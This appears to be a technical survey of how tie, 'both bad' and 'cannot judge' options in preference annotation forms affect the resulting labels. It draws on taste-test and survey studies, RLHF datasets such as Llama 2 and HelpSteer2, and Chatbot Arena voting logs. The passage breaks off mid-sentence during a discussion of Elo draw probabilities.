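Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 people pairs of identical samples, mostly potato chips. When the answer sheet had a single "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it. Placing the option first, second or third made no significant difference. Korean participants chose it less often than Americans did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, extended the test to orange juice and cookies, and again a majority reported a preference.

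Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, call the finding well established. It probably occurs because the test itself suggests there is a difference to find. A person given two cups and asked which is nicer will tend to look for an answer.

A tie button therefore removes only some of the arbitrary choices from preference labels. In the worked example, 579 of 1,000 raters saw no difference. Suppose only 30% of them press "tie", as in the chip tests, and the rest choose A or B at random. A then gets about 555 votes and B about 272. If the developer drops the ties, the fitted margin is 0.71, which is much closer to the 0.58 from a form with no tie option than to the 1.64 from one where everyone without a preference presses "tie". The 30% rate comes from tests with snacks and could be quite different for text.

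The number of neutral options also matters. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three "no preference" options, still with identical samples, up to about 60% of people chose one of them. A form that adds "both good" and "both bad" to its two winner buttons may therefore collect more neutral labels than a form with one tie button, even for the same pairs of answers. The tie parameter that a team fits to such data depends on the form as well as the raters.

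People can also rate each sample separately, and the researcher can count equal ratings as no preference. Kim and colleagues found slightly fewer false preferences with this method. A six-point scale produced the fewest, which the paper attributes to its smaller number of categories, not to any change in how people thought. With fewer categories, two ratings are more likely to match. The same would apply to annotators who grade each answer on a scale, so the tie rate on a five-point scale is a poor guide to the tie rate on a ten-point one.

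People sometimes answer "no preference" even when they notice a difference. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2018) had 90 consumers compare two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks using three test methods. The "no preference" share stayed below 30% in all of them, and some of the people who chose it could tell the samples apart. Rao and Kupper, by contrast, treat a tie as a difference too small to perceive. A rater may likewise see that one answer is a list and the other a paragraph, and prefer neither.

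False preferences are so common that taste researchers don't assume a baseline of zero. Jeon and colleagues propose comparing replies to a real pair with replies to an identical pair, after adjusting for serving order. Others drop everyone who states a false preference, although *Paired preference tests* notes that this greatly reduces the sample. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) discusses serving three samples, two of them identical, as another way to allow for people's tendency to state a preference.

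Tests with identical samples cannot show whether false preferences favor a particular kind of product, because the samples differ only in position and label. If the tester varies the order, the false preferences should even out. Two equally good answers to a prompt, however, nearly always differ in length, tone or layout, so a rater who feels obliged to choose can base the choice on one of those differences.

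### When buyers may choose nothing

Studies of shopping decisions come closer to that question, because the products differ. Dhar and Simonson (2003), in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, compared people who had to pick a product with people who could also decline to buy. Products that were average on every feature lost relative share when people could decline. The option to decline also weakened the compromise effect, the tendency to pick a middle product between two extremes.

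The compromise effect needs at least three products, so it can't occur in a comparison of two answers. One conjecture is that the result for average products carries over, and a bland, unobjectionable answer would beat a bolder one mainly among raters who would rather have picked neither. Declining to buy is closer to a "both flawed" label than to a tie, since it rejects everything on offer.

### From survey panels to raters of long answers

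The experiments required much less work than annotation does. A survey respondent reads one sentence about the minimum wage, and a taster eats a chip. A rater may have to read two pages of text and check a calculation, so a tie button saves far more effort. Krosnick and colleagues found that respondents chose "no opinion" most often under conditions such as low effort and late placement in the questionnaire, and similar conditions are common in a long annotation shift. Satisficing is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for raters than it was for respondents, though much depends on how the platform pays for skipped items.

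The results on knowledge probably carry over better. Elkjær and Wlezien found that forcing people to choose did the most damage where they knew least, and a non-specialist rater comparing two answers about contract law is much like a poorly informed voter asked about the estate tax. Their results suggest that leaving out a "can't tell" button does little harm on everyday prompts that any adult can judge, but could hide most of a real majority on specialist prompts.

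The size of any shift in win rates is the result least likely to carry over to other material, because it depends on what raters fall back on when they must pick a winner. On policy questions they can follow a party line, while with identical chips they have nothing to go on. With language-model answers they can use length and formatting, which they see before they have judged the content.

A split-ballot test on raters can measure this directly. The team would show the same pairs to two random groups, one with a tie button and one without, and compare how often the longer answer wins in each. Some pairs would need a known better answer, because otherwise the team would learn only that the two forms differ, which is the difficulty Kalton and Schuman described. The team would also need to record reading time. If the tie button mostly replaces quick votes for the longer answer, it is removing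 votes cast out of habit. If ties are common on pairs where one answer contains a plain error, raters are using the button to avoid reading.

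## Published preference datasets: the options offered and the labels that resulted

Developers who publish preference datasets have mostly followed convention in choosing which options to offer raters, whereas survey researchers have tested such choices by experiment. Some forms include a tie button, some deliberately omit it, and one merges it with "unsure". Each team used its own prompts, answers and raters, so comparing two datasets does not isolate the effect of an option as a split-ballot test would. The datasets show how often raters fail to agree on a winner, and how many of those cases developers remove before training.

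### Early forms

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues recorded ties as 0.5 and left out pairs that raters could not compare. Their contractors needed only three to five seconds per pair. Their remark that ties are informative, however, concerned a simulated rater. In Atari games where points are rare, two short clips often both score nothing, and the simulated rater then reported indifference. Those ties were exact, unlike a person's tie between two long answers.

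*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of the same name, describes more than 1.4 million comparisons. Raters had to choose an answer and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". The last grade merges a tie with insufficient evidence. A rater who found two recipes equally good would still have to pick one and would then use this grade, as would a rater who couldn't follow either of two proofs.

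Meta then checked how often its reward models predicted the rater's choice on pairs held out from training.

| Grade the rater gave | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

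At least 11% of the safety test pairs must have had the lowest grade, because the safety model's overall accuracy is below its accuracy on "slightly better" pairs.

The 55% is also some evidence against a strong tie-breaking habit. If unsure raters had picked the longer answer 80% of the time, a reward model could have predicted most of their choices by adding a length bonus just large enough to decide close pairs. The raters may still have had habits that the text doesn't reveal, such as favoring one side of the screen, or opposite habits that canceled out.

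Meta used the grades in training by subtracting an amount k, larger for stronger preferences, from the margin m between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, which made the loss −log σ(m − k). This trains the reward model to give clear pairs wider margins. It doesn't turn the lowest grade into a tie, because training on that label still raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's at every margin. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta dropped the k term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

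For safety prompts, Meta also collected an absolute judgment of whether each answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the chosen answer was safe in the remaining 18%. Raters still picked a winner when both answers were unsafe, so the labels for those pairs show which answer was better and that neither was acceptable. Meta excluded pairs in which the chosen answer was unsafe and the other was safe because it believed people would prefer the safer answer.

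In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested a measure of how closely machine-written text resembles human writing. They had 214 crowd workers compare continuations of web text on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. They asked workers to use the tie "extremely sparingly", for no more than one pair in ten on any question. They then assigned each tie to one of the two continuations at random and fitted a Bradley–Terry model.

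With so few ties, the random assignment does little harm. If A wins 60 comparisons, B wins 30 and 10 are ties, the expected count becomes 65 to 35 and the fitted margin is 0.62 instead of 0.69. The quota may matter more, because a worker who has used it up must break further ties personally, and those choices can follow a habit, unlike the computer's random assignments.

### Six grades of preference and no tie

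*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose annotation form offers three grades of preference for each answer and no tie. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", is for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless. The team left out the tie to discourage raters from staying neutral and to make them look closely at small differences. This reasoning is much like the satisficing argument in survey research.

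The guidelines cover each situation in which a rater may have no clear winner. Raters unsure of a fact should search the internet. Some raters skipped tasks they could not rate effectively. Raters should choose "neither" only for egregious faults. The guidelines give the example of a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco, where one answer gives 8 p.m. and the other 10 p.m., but the correct time is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day. If two answers are otherwise tied, raters should prefer the shorter one.

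This last rule replaces each rater's habit with a written instruction, but it affects the labels in the same way. In the earlier example of two equally good answers, where two-thirds of raters see a tie, the shorter answer would get 83% of the labels and a fitted margin of 1.6 if every rater followed the rule. The rule could offset a habit of choosing longer answers, and the guidelines penalize unnecessary length anyway. But the resulting label reflects the developer's taste for brevity, and it is indistinguishable from the label of a rater who really preferred the shorter answer.

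Three to five raters labeled each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The team kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the pairs. They then rounded the average of the three ratings to a whole number. In 22% of the samples the average rounded to zero, and the team dropped those too because low-confidence preferences might add noise. This left 7,118 pairs.

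With three ratings, each of these zeros means that two raters found one answer slightly better and the third found the other slightly better, because ratings that lie on both sides of zero and span at most two points must each be −1 or 1. They are not agreed ties, since the form gave raters no way to record a tie. Once the zeros are removed, the three kept ratings for a pair always favor the same answer.

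That unanimity comes partly from the filter. Suppose raters see no difference between two answers and press one of the two "slightly better" buttons at random.

| Raters on the pair | Chance that the pair averages to zero and drops out | Chance that it stays in as a slight win |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |

Five raters who can't tell two answers apart will always produce a winner, because at least three of them must choose the same one. Adding raters therefore makes this filter worse at catching ties.

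The filter can also discard strong dissent. If three raters find Response 2 slightly better and two find Response 1 much better, the kept ratings are 1, 1 and 1. The pair is labeled a slight preference for Response 2, although the average of all five ratings is −0.6, in favor of Response 1.

Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 without the zeros. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outliers effectively improves agreement. But some of this increase is automatic, because choosing the closest three of four or five ratings would raise agreement even among random ratings. The higher figure describes the remaining labels and provides little evidence of how well people agree on such pairs.

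Raters on this project also scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 before comparing the two, so the same people judged the same pairs both with and without the option of rating them equal. About 27% of the pairs had equal helpfulness scores. In 45.5% of those pairs, the forced comparison still gave a consistent preference for one answer, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that comparisons capture finer distinctions than scores do. They may be right, but the 45.5% figure can't confirm it without the number of raters on each pair. Guessing alone would produce a consistent preference in 25% of pairs with three raters and 62.5% of pairs with four, and the rule favoring shorter answers would raise both percentages.

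Using the grades improved training. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, a model trained only on winners and losers scored 91.5. Multiplying each pair's loss by its grade, so that a slight preference counted a third as much as a strong one, raised the score to 92.7. Meta's margin term did not improve the overall score in the same comparison. Grades can therefore reduce the influence of close calls even when the form has no tie option.

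In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same seven options for 40,476 pairs, with specialist raters for science, code and languages other than English. They released the pairs whose ratings averaged to zero but did not train on them.

The two datasets treat "neither" labels differently. For the first, the team excluded only the "neither" label itself and kept the pair's other ratings. Fewer than 10% of the samples ended up with under three usable ratings, counting losses from both "neither" labels and skipped tasks. For the second, a single "neither" label removed the whole pair, so adding raters makes removal more likely. If each rater independently has a 10% chance of choosing "neither", the pair has a 27% chance of removal with three raters and 41% with five. The removed pairs probably come disproportionately from hard prompts, where models fail most often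 and where a developer may most want to know which of two wrong answers is better.

### Near-zero margins in a dataset with no ties

HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that contains the running-routine pair, labels one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected, so researchers have to infer which pairs are ties. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), a different group from the NVIDIA one, trained ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders. For each training pair, they averaged the ten models' margins between the chosen and rejected answers.

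The average margin was below zero for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one", the rejected answer gives a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average margin is −5.86. This looks like a plain labeling mistake, which a tie button would not have prevented.

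To find out which labels were useful, the group sorted the training pairs by average margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest fifth did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and flipping those labels raised accuracy to about normal. The next fifth, roughly 30,000 pairs, had margins around zero. Models trained only on those pairs were right about half the time, so they learned almost nothing from them.

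GPT-4's choices are consistent with this. In groups of 500 validation pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest margins, 54.4% in the group with margins nearest zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest margins. The 54.4% rate is close to what would be expected from two raters choosing at random.

The share of near-zero margins is a poor count of ties. When raters break ties by a shared habit, those pairs can have clear margins and go uncounted. The share also includes pairs with a real difference that was too subtle for these seven-billion-parameter models to detect. In a second dataset, of summaries, only about 15% of the pairs had a negative average margin, so the amount of noise depends on the task as well as the annotation form.

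*Less is More* (2025), a study of how to select preference data, also found margins concentrated around zero in HH-RLHF, the summary data and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. One of its measures came from a separately trained reward model, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to the ten models. Another came from a DPO model trained on only 2,000 pairs. DPO starts every pair at a margin of zero, so many of those margins may be small because training had barely begun.

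### Agreed ties and split votes

Datasets with several labels per pair allow a more direct look at ties. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously published only merged versions. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who could call a tie or mark either answer as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The paper treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. Raw agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

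"Diverging Preferences" sorts the causes of annotator disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten types under four headings: unclear tasks, style, refusals and errors. The list is based on 100 pairs per dataset that annotators disagreed on, and three authors then labeled 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes. Besides length, the most common were formatting (20% of the MultiPref sample and 32% of the HelpSteer2 sample) and prompts open to more than one reading (20% and 22%). Taste was a cause in 14% and 22%, including a pair of recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". In 20% of the MultiPref sample, both responses were refusals but differed in manner.

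The main experiment trained reward models on each dataset and measured how strongly they favored one answer in each new pair. The figures below are the average probability that a Bradley–Terry model gave to whichever answer it scored higher. A value of 0.5 would mean the model was indifferent on every pair.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, trained on majority votes | MultiPref, trained on every label | HelpSteer2, trained on majority votes | HelpSteer2, trained on every label |
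|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters split | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Raters split, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, split pairs had about the same values as agreed pairs under either kind of training. On HelpSteer2, split pairs had somewhat lower values, though still well above 0.5.

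The models handled agreed ties better. On MultiPref, 0.786 corresponds to a margin of about 1.3 and 0.663 to about 0.7, so the typical margin on a tie was roughly half as wide. The gap on HelpSteer2 was smaller but in the same direction. A model whose formula doesn't allow for ties can therefore still learn that some pairs are close. This fits the earlier theoretical result that leaving out the tie option does not by itself create false certainty. The remaining margin on ties isn't necessarily a bias, because this measure always counts the answer the model favors, and random errors in the scores therefore push it above 0.5.

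The difference probably arises because tied answers often resemble each other, whereas answers that divide raters differ in something visible, such as length or layout. The model can reward that feature even though people disagree about whether it is good. If so, a small margin is a reasonable indicator of a tie but a poor indicator that raters are split.

The results for detecting splits support this reading. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins identified the pairs with strong preferences on both sides, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than chance. Their own reward model, which predicts an average and a spread for each answer, scored 0.615 and 0.582 and predicted preferences about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model. Their model trains on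 all the grades, including ties, which it represents as a difference of less than half a point between two scores.

An automated judge behaved much like the reward models. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where raters agreed on a winner, 73.8% of the pairs where they split, and 42.6% of the pairs they agreed were ties. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9%.

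In 141 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs (28%), most raters chose a tie. If the pairs in *MAUVE* had been equally close, its limit of one tie in ten would have forced raters to pick a winner in most of the tied pairs. The 28% includes only pairs where a majority chose a tie, so individual raters may have chosen it more or less often.

Distinguishing ties from disagreement among raters takes more raters per item than most datasets have. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended questions, calls three raters per item sparse and uses many more, who score individual answers and also compare answers in pairs. It then examines answers of similar quality separately from answers with high disagreement. Three labels per pair could separate these groups only roughly.

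### Recent forms that keep ties

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has the largest of several recent datasets that keep ties, though it is still small, with 821 usable judgments. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. One answer in each pair used stored facts about the person and the other did not. Participants judged the answers "about the same" 148 times (18%), even though a language model had screened the pairs for substantial differences, keeping 15 candidates out of 100 for each participant. Evidently, a person can have no preference between two answers that differ substantially.

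Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later. They favored the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore built their reward model only on the 291 strong preferences, which left out nearly two-thirds of the judgments. The evidence for that decision is weak, because a 15-point gap between groups this small could be due to chance. A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, although it is a small one.

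Some forms for checking finished models or machine-made labels also offer a tie option. *TaP* (2025) used "Response A Win", "Response B Win" and "Tie" to check preference labels that language models had produced. On 300 pairs, agreement between human raters approached 80%, higher than the 60% to 70% that Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite for OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters. The tie option may not be the reason, because the answers in each pair came from two different language models and the differences between them may have been easier to see.

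*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) lists "Tie" and "Both Fail" as separate options and tells raters to ignore formatting marks. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a tie and tells raters they need not force a preference, but its fourth option, "Both bad / cannot judge", combines two different answers. Its raters had a degree in science or engineering and saw a reference answer, so most of those labels may well mean "both bad". Without a reference answer, the combined label would be much harder to interpret.

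The table compares these forms. A dash means that the published description lists no such option.

| Form | Tie | Both flawed | Cannot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | yes | – | yes |
| *Llama 2* | merged with "unsure", after naming a winner | "both unsafe", on safety prompts only | merged with "negligibly better" |
| *MAUVE* | yes, at most one pair in ten | – | – |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | no | yes, for egregious faults | by skipping the task |
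| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | yes | – | – |
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | yes | yes | – |
| *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* | yes | merged with "cannot judge" | merged with "both bad" |

None of these datasets lists tie, both-flawed and insufficient-evidence as separate options. The share of undecided labels varies widely even when the annotation form stays the same, so it is a poor basis for ranking the forms. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, under the standard instructions for using stored facts, annotators called 21.1% of the pairs a tie when GPT-5.2 had written both answers and 9.8% when Gemini 3.1 Pro had.

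The two NVIDIA datasets show the same problem on a larger scale. In the first, averaged ratings cluster around zero. In the second, which has the same seven options, ratings for general, science and code prompts peak near −2 and 2, while ratings for multilingual prompts again peak near zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the raters for the general, science and code prompts, may have trained those raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. Their other explanation is that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, may have been easier.

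Neither explanation is enough alone. Scale AI also supplied the raters for the first dataset, and ShareGPT was the source of both that dataset's prompts and the second dataset's code prompts. Yet ratings peak at zero in the first dataset, while ratings for the code prompts peak on either side of zero.

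## Tie and both-are-bad votes on public comparison sites

On the public site Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It has no button for insufficient evidence, so a visitor who can't judge must pick one of these four options or leave without voting, and the log doesn't record those who leave.

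Visitors often use the tie and "both are bad" buttons. Chen, Zheng and Zhu, in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed the site's public log from May 2023, just after the site added the "both are bad" button, to mid-August 2024. Of 1,795,852 votes, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". The site kept the same four buttons throughout, so researchers can also use the log to check whether people's use of them changed.

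### Harsher votes on unchanged models

To look for such a change, the researchers kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models stayed the same throughout, such as dated versions that a vendor promises not to update and models with published weights. They describe each vote by the quality the voter perceives in each answer, q_A and q_B, and the voter's threshold r, the lowest quality the voter accepts.

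both bad, if max(q_A, q_B) < r

otherwise, a vote for the answer with the higher q

Say the two answers deserve a 4 and a 6 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the second answer. A voter with a threshold of 7 presses "both are bad", although the second answer is still two points better. On a form with one vote per pair, the absolute judgment therefore replaces the relative one. (The formula has no place for ties. Presumably a tie on Arena usually means that both answers were acceptable and about equal.)

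The share of "both are bad" votes can rise even when the two models stay the same. Thresholds may go up. Voters may read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers q. The answers may also actually get worse, for instance because people ask harder questions. The table gives the trends in percentage points a month, comparing each pair of models only with itself.

| Outcome | Average share | Change per month, May 2023 to August 2024 | Change per month, January to August 2024 |
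|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen pairs of models that voters often compared in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, and in 2024 they drew from the two models' wins in proportion to their size, as the extra neutral answers drew from the two sides in Presser and Schuman's surveys. The stronger model's share of the remaining wins moved by less than two points either way in the 2024 data, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, when it at one point stood 9.4 points below its May level, but 92% of the votes date from 2024.

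The share of ties may not have stayed flat. If ties had also lost votes proportionally, their share would have fallen by about 0.4 percentage points a month, which is within the margin of error of the estimate for the whole period.

Across the whole site, the raw share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. The models improved considerably over that period: a typical one from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. The raw share therefore did not reflect the improvement in quality.

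### Were the voters harsher, or the questions harder?

New, stricter visitors could produce the same trend even if no individual voter became stricter. To test this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed individual voters, identified in the log by a scrambled form of their network address. Among 24,508 addresses active for at least a month, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same address judged the same two models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, but the margin of error is wide because only 11,642 votes qualify.

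The chance that a newcomer's first recorded vote was "both are bad" also rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival, which practice on the site can't explain. Voters did not become harsher right after seeing a strong model, which suggests that their expectations shifted slowly, rather than that they were briefly comparing new answers with a better one they had just seen.

These tests rule out a changing crowd as the whole explanation, but they don't rule out harder prompts, because the same person can learn to ask harder questions. The log contains no prompt text, but it has labels for language, code, math and seven aspects of difficulty. Controlling for these labels and conversation length lowers the trend only to 1.57 points. On easy, single-turn English prompts, it is 1.30 points. The recorded prompt features explain only 2% of the variation in votes. If unrecorded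 features distort the trend as strongly as the recorded ones do, recorded and unrecorded features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation for the trend to disappear. That seems unlikely for a yes-or-no vote, but it is possible.

The vendors could also have run an unchanged model with different settings, or Arena could have changed its page in a way that made voters more likely to click the fourth button. The trend stays positive among models whose answers kept a steady length (1.16 points) and within the periods between page changes (1.03 to 2.61 points).

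Even if the voters changed, the log can't show whether they raised their standards or read more closely. It also can't establish why they changed. The obvious explanation is that people got used to better models, but nobody recorded which other systems each voter had used. The average rating of the models on Arena rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit as well. A network address may represent a whole office, and Arena's visitors are people who like comparing AI models. The log ends in August 2024, so it can't show whether standards have kept rising since.

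Much of the trend can be removed without knowing its cause. For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated monthly changes in the "both are bad" share on pairs without that model, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results. If the share rose by nine points on a model's own pairs and by eight on pairs without it, one point would remain. This adjustment reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

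The correction removes whatever the models share, so it would also remove the effect of prompts that had become harder for all of them. Its success shows that the drift was common to the models, but doesn't add to the evidence that voters caused it. Either way, a team that collects "both flawed" labels needs to date them, and can use fixed reference pairs to measure how much the standard has changed.

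### Draws and easy questions

Ties held steady on Arena, but their meaning is less clear. In chess ratings, a draw counts as evidence that two players are about equally strong, and most rankings of language models have adopted that interpretation. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested it on three sets of Arena votes, covering 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of search agents and 30,000 of models that read images. Draws made up 30% to 40% of each set.

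They went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each outcome from the two models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. They predicted a draw when the ratings were close. One version moved the two ratings closer together after a draw, as is standard, while the other left them unchanged. Skipping the updates for draws raised prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the votes to be predicted still included draws. The absolute gains are small; with Bradley–Terry ratings on the search data, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping an equal number of randomly chosen votes brought no improvement, so the gains did not come from simply making fewer updates.

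This result is weaker evidence against the chess reading than it appears. Under Davidson's formula, draws are most common between equals, but dropping them still gives the right margins, while counting them as half a win shrinks every margin. Predictions may therefore improve without draws only because half a win is a poor way to count them. Uneven shrinkage could also explain the smaller improvement in predicting winners, because it can change which model is ahead, whereas shrinking every margin equally can't.

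Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two competing models' ratings mattered much less. Draws were rarer only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where they were 4% to 11% less likely.

A weak model and a strong one will both say Paris when asked for the capital of France, and a voter will call it a tie. The tie is a valid training label because a preference label compares the two answers, and these are equal. But it is limited evidence of which model is better, since models of different strength can give the same answer.

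### Do closely matched models tie more often?

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Among the 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, pairs tended to tie more often when the stronger model's lead was smaller (correlation −0.575). Lee measured the lead as the number of percentage points by which the stronger model's share of decisive votes exceeded 50%. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among pairs with a lead of ten points or less.

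The unit of analysis explains part of the difference. Lee averages hundreds of votes on different prompts for each pair of models. If every pair gets a similar mix of easy and hard questions, the effect of the question cancels out between pairs, and the lead is one of the few remaining explanations for the tie rate. The question still varies between single votes, so it can be the better predictor there. A small effect can also produce a strong correlation. If tie rates fell smoothly from 21% to 19% as the lead grew, the correlation would be near −1.

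But averaging can't be the full explanation, because Tang and colleagues also averaged over thousands of votes in each band of rating gaps. Their data and Lee's seem to differ in what counts as a draw. Tang and colleagues describe only three outcomes, and their 30% to 40% of draws is close to the 36% that ties and "both are bad" votes together make up in the Arena log. Lee's median of 11.4% is too low to include both. Suppose ties fall from 21% in close pairs to 11% in lopsided ones, while "both are bad" stays at 17%. The risk ratio for lopsided versus close pairs is 0.52 for ties alone and 0.74 for both kinds of vote combined, so merging them hides nearly half of the contrast.

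Merging tie and both-are-bad votes could also hide an effect of question difficulty. Hard prompts should produce fewer ties between two good answers and more pairs of bad answers, and these changes would offset each other in a merged count. That would fit the finding that draws were unusually common only at the easy end of the scale.

The gap in strength between the paired models also matters. In Lee's median pair, the stronger model won 82% of the decisive votes, compared with the two-thirds typical of the larger Arena log. The tie formulas predict very little change over ordinary gaps. If equal models draw 36% of the time, the expected risk ratios for less equal models are as follows.

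| Decisive votes split | Davidson | Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

These are about the size of the ratios Tang and colleagues found at their widest gaps. So even if closeness produces draws, one would expect a nearly flat line, provided most models in their data were fairly well matched.

The two studies don't contradict each other, but the claim that draws have no real connection with closeness is too strong. In Lee's data, the tie rate falls faster than the formulas predict as pairs become less close. Given a 21% tie rate for close pairs, the formulas predict 15% to 17% for the median pair, but the median tie rate over all pairs was lower. The sample had only six close pairs, so the exact slope means little.

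The closeness of two models' ratings alone poorly predicts how often they will tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* fitted 1.37 million Arena comparisons and found that a single tie parameter for all pairs predicted ties badly. Letting the parameter depend on the pair of models roughly halved the typical error on held-out data, although the version with the most parameters overfitted and lost the gain. Two models can evidently tie often for reasons their ratings don't capture, perhaps because they had similar training and write similar answers.

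### A separate probability for "both are bad"

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, built a ranking method that uses all four buttons. They train a language model to read a prompt and output a score for every competing model on that prompt, along with a tie parameter λ. Ties can then be common on easy questions without making the models look equal elsewhere. For "both are bad" they add an imaginary bad model whose score is fixed at zero. With a and b for e raised to the scores of A and B, the probabilities are

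P(A wins) = a / (a + λb + 1)

P(B wins) = b / (b + λa + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + a + b)

and a tie takes what is left. In the example below λ is 2 and A is twice as strong as B in both rows.

| Pair | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models, a = 8 and b = 4 | 47% | 19% | 26% | 8% |
| Weak models, a = 2 and b = 1 | 40% | 17% | 18% | 25% |

The Bradley–Terry model does not distinguish between these two pairs. In this method, the "both are bad" option fixes the zero point, so a score gives some information about absolute quality. As expected, weaker pairs on Arena receive more "both are bad" votes, but the difference is small. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that these votes made up 20.4% of the total in the weakest third of pairs and 14.5% in the strongest third.

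This method assumes that the imaginary bad model stays equally bad, but voters' standards drift, so a fit that pools votes from 2023 and 2024 would mix two standards. Frick and colleagues tested their method by sending each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score, and this system took first place on Arena in January 2025. Every version they entered used the four-button formula, so the test cannot show how much the extra votes contributed.

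### Counting every vote without a winner as half a win

The simpler practice is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Chen, Zheng and Zhu count "both are bad" votes the same way when they calculate the models' ratings. Half-wins shrink the fitted margins, as coin flips do.

This practice has a built-in assumption about how often draws occur. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) works out which probabilities would make it the correct method for Elo, the rating system used in chess. If Φ is A's expected score, they are

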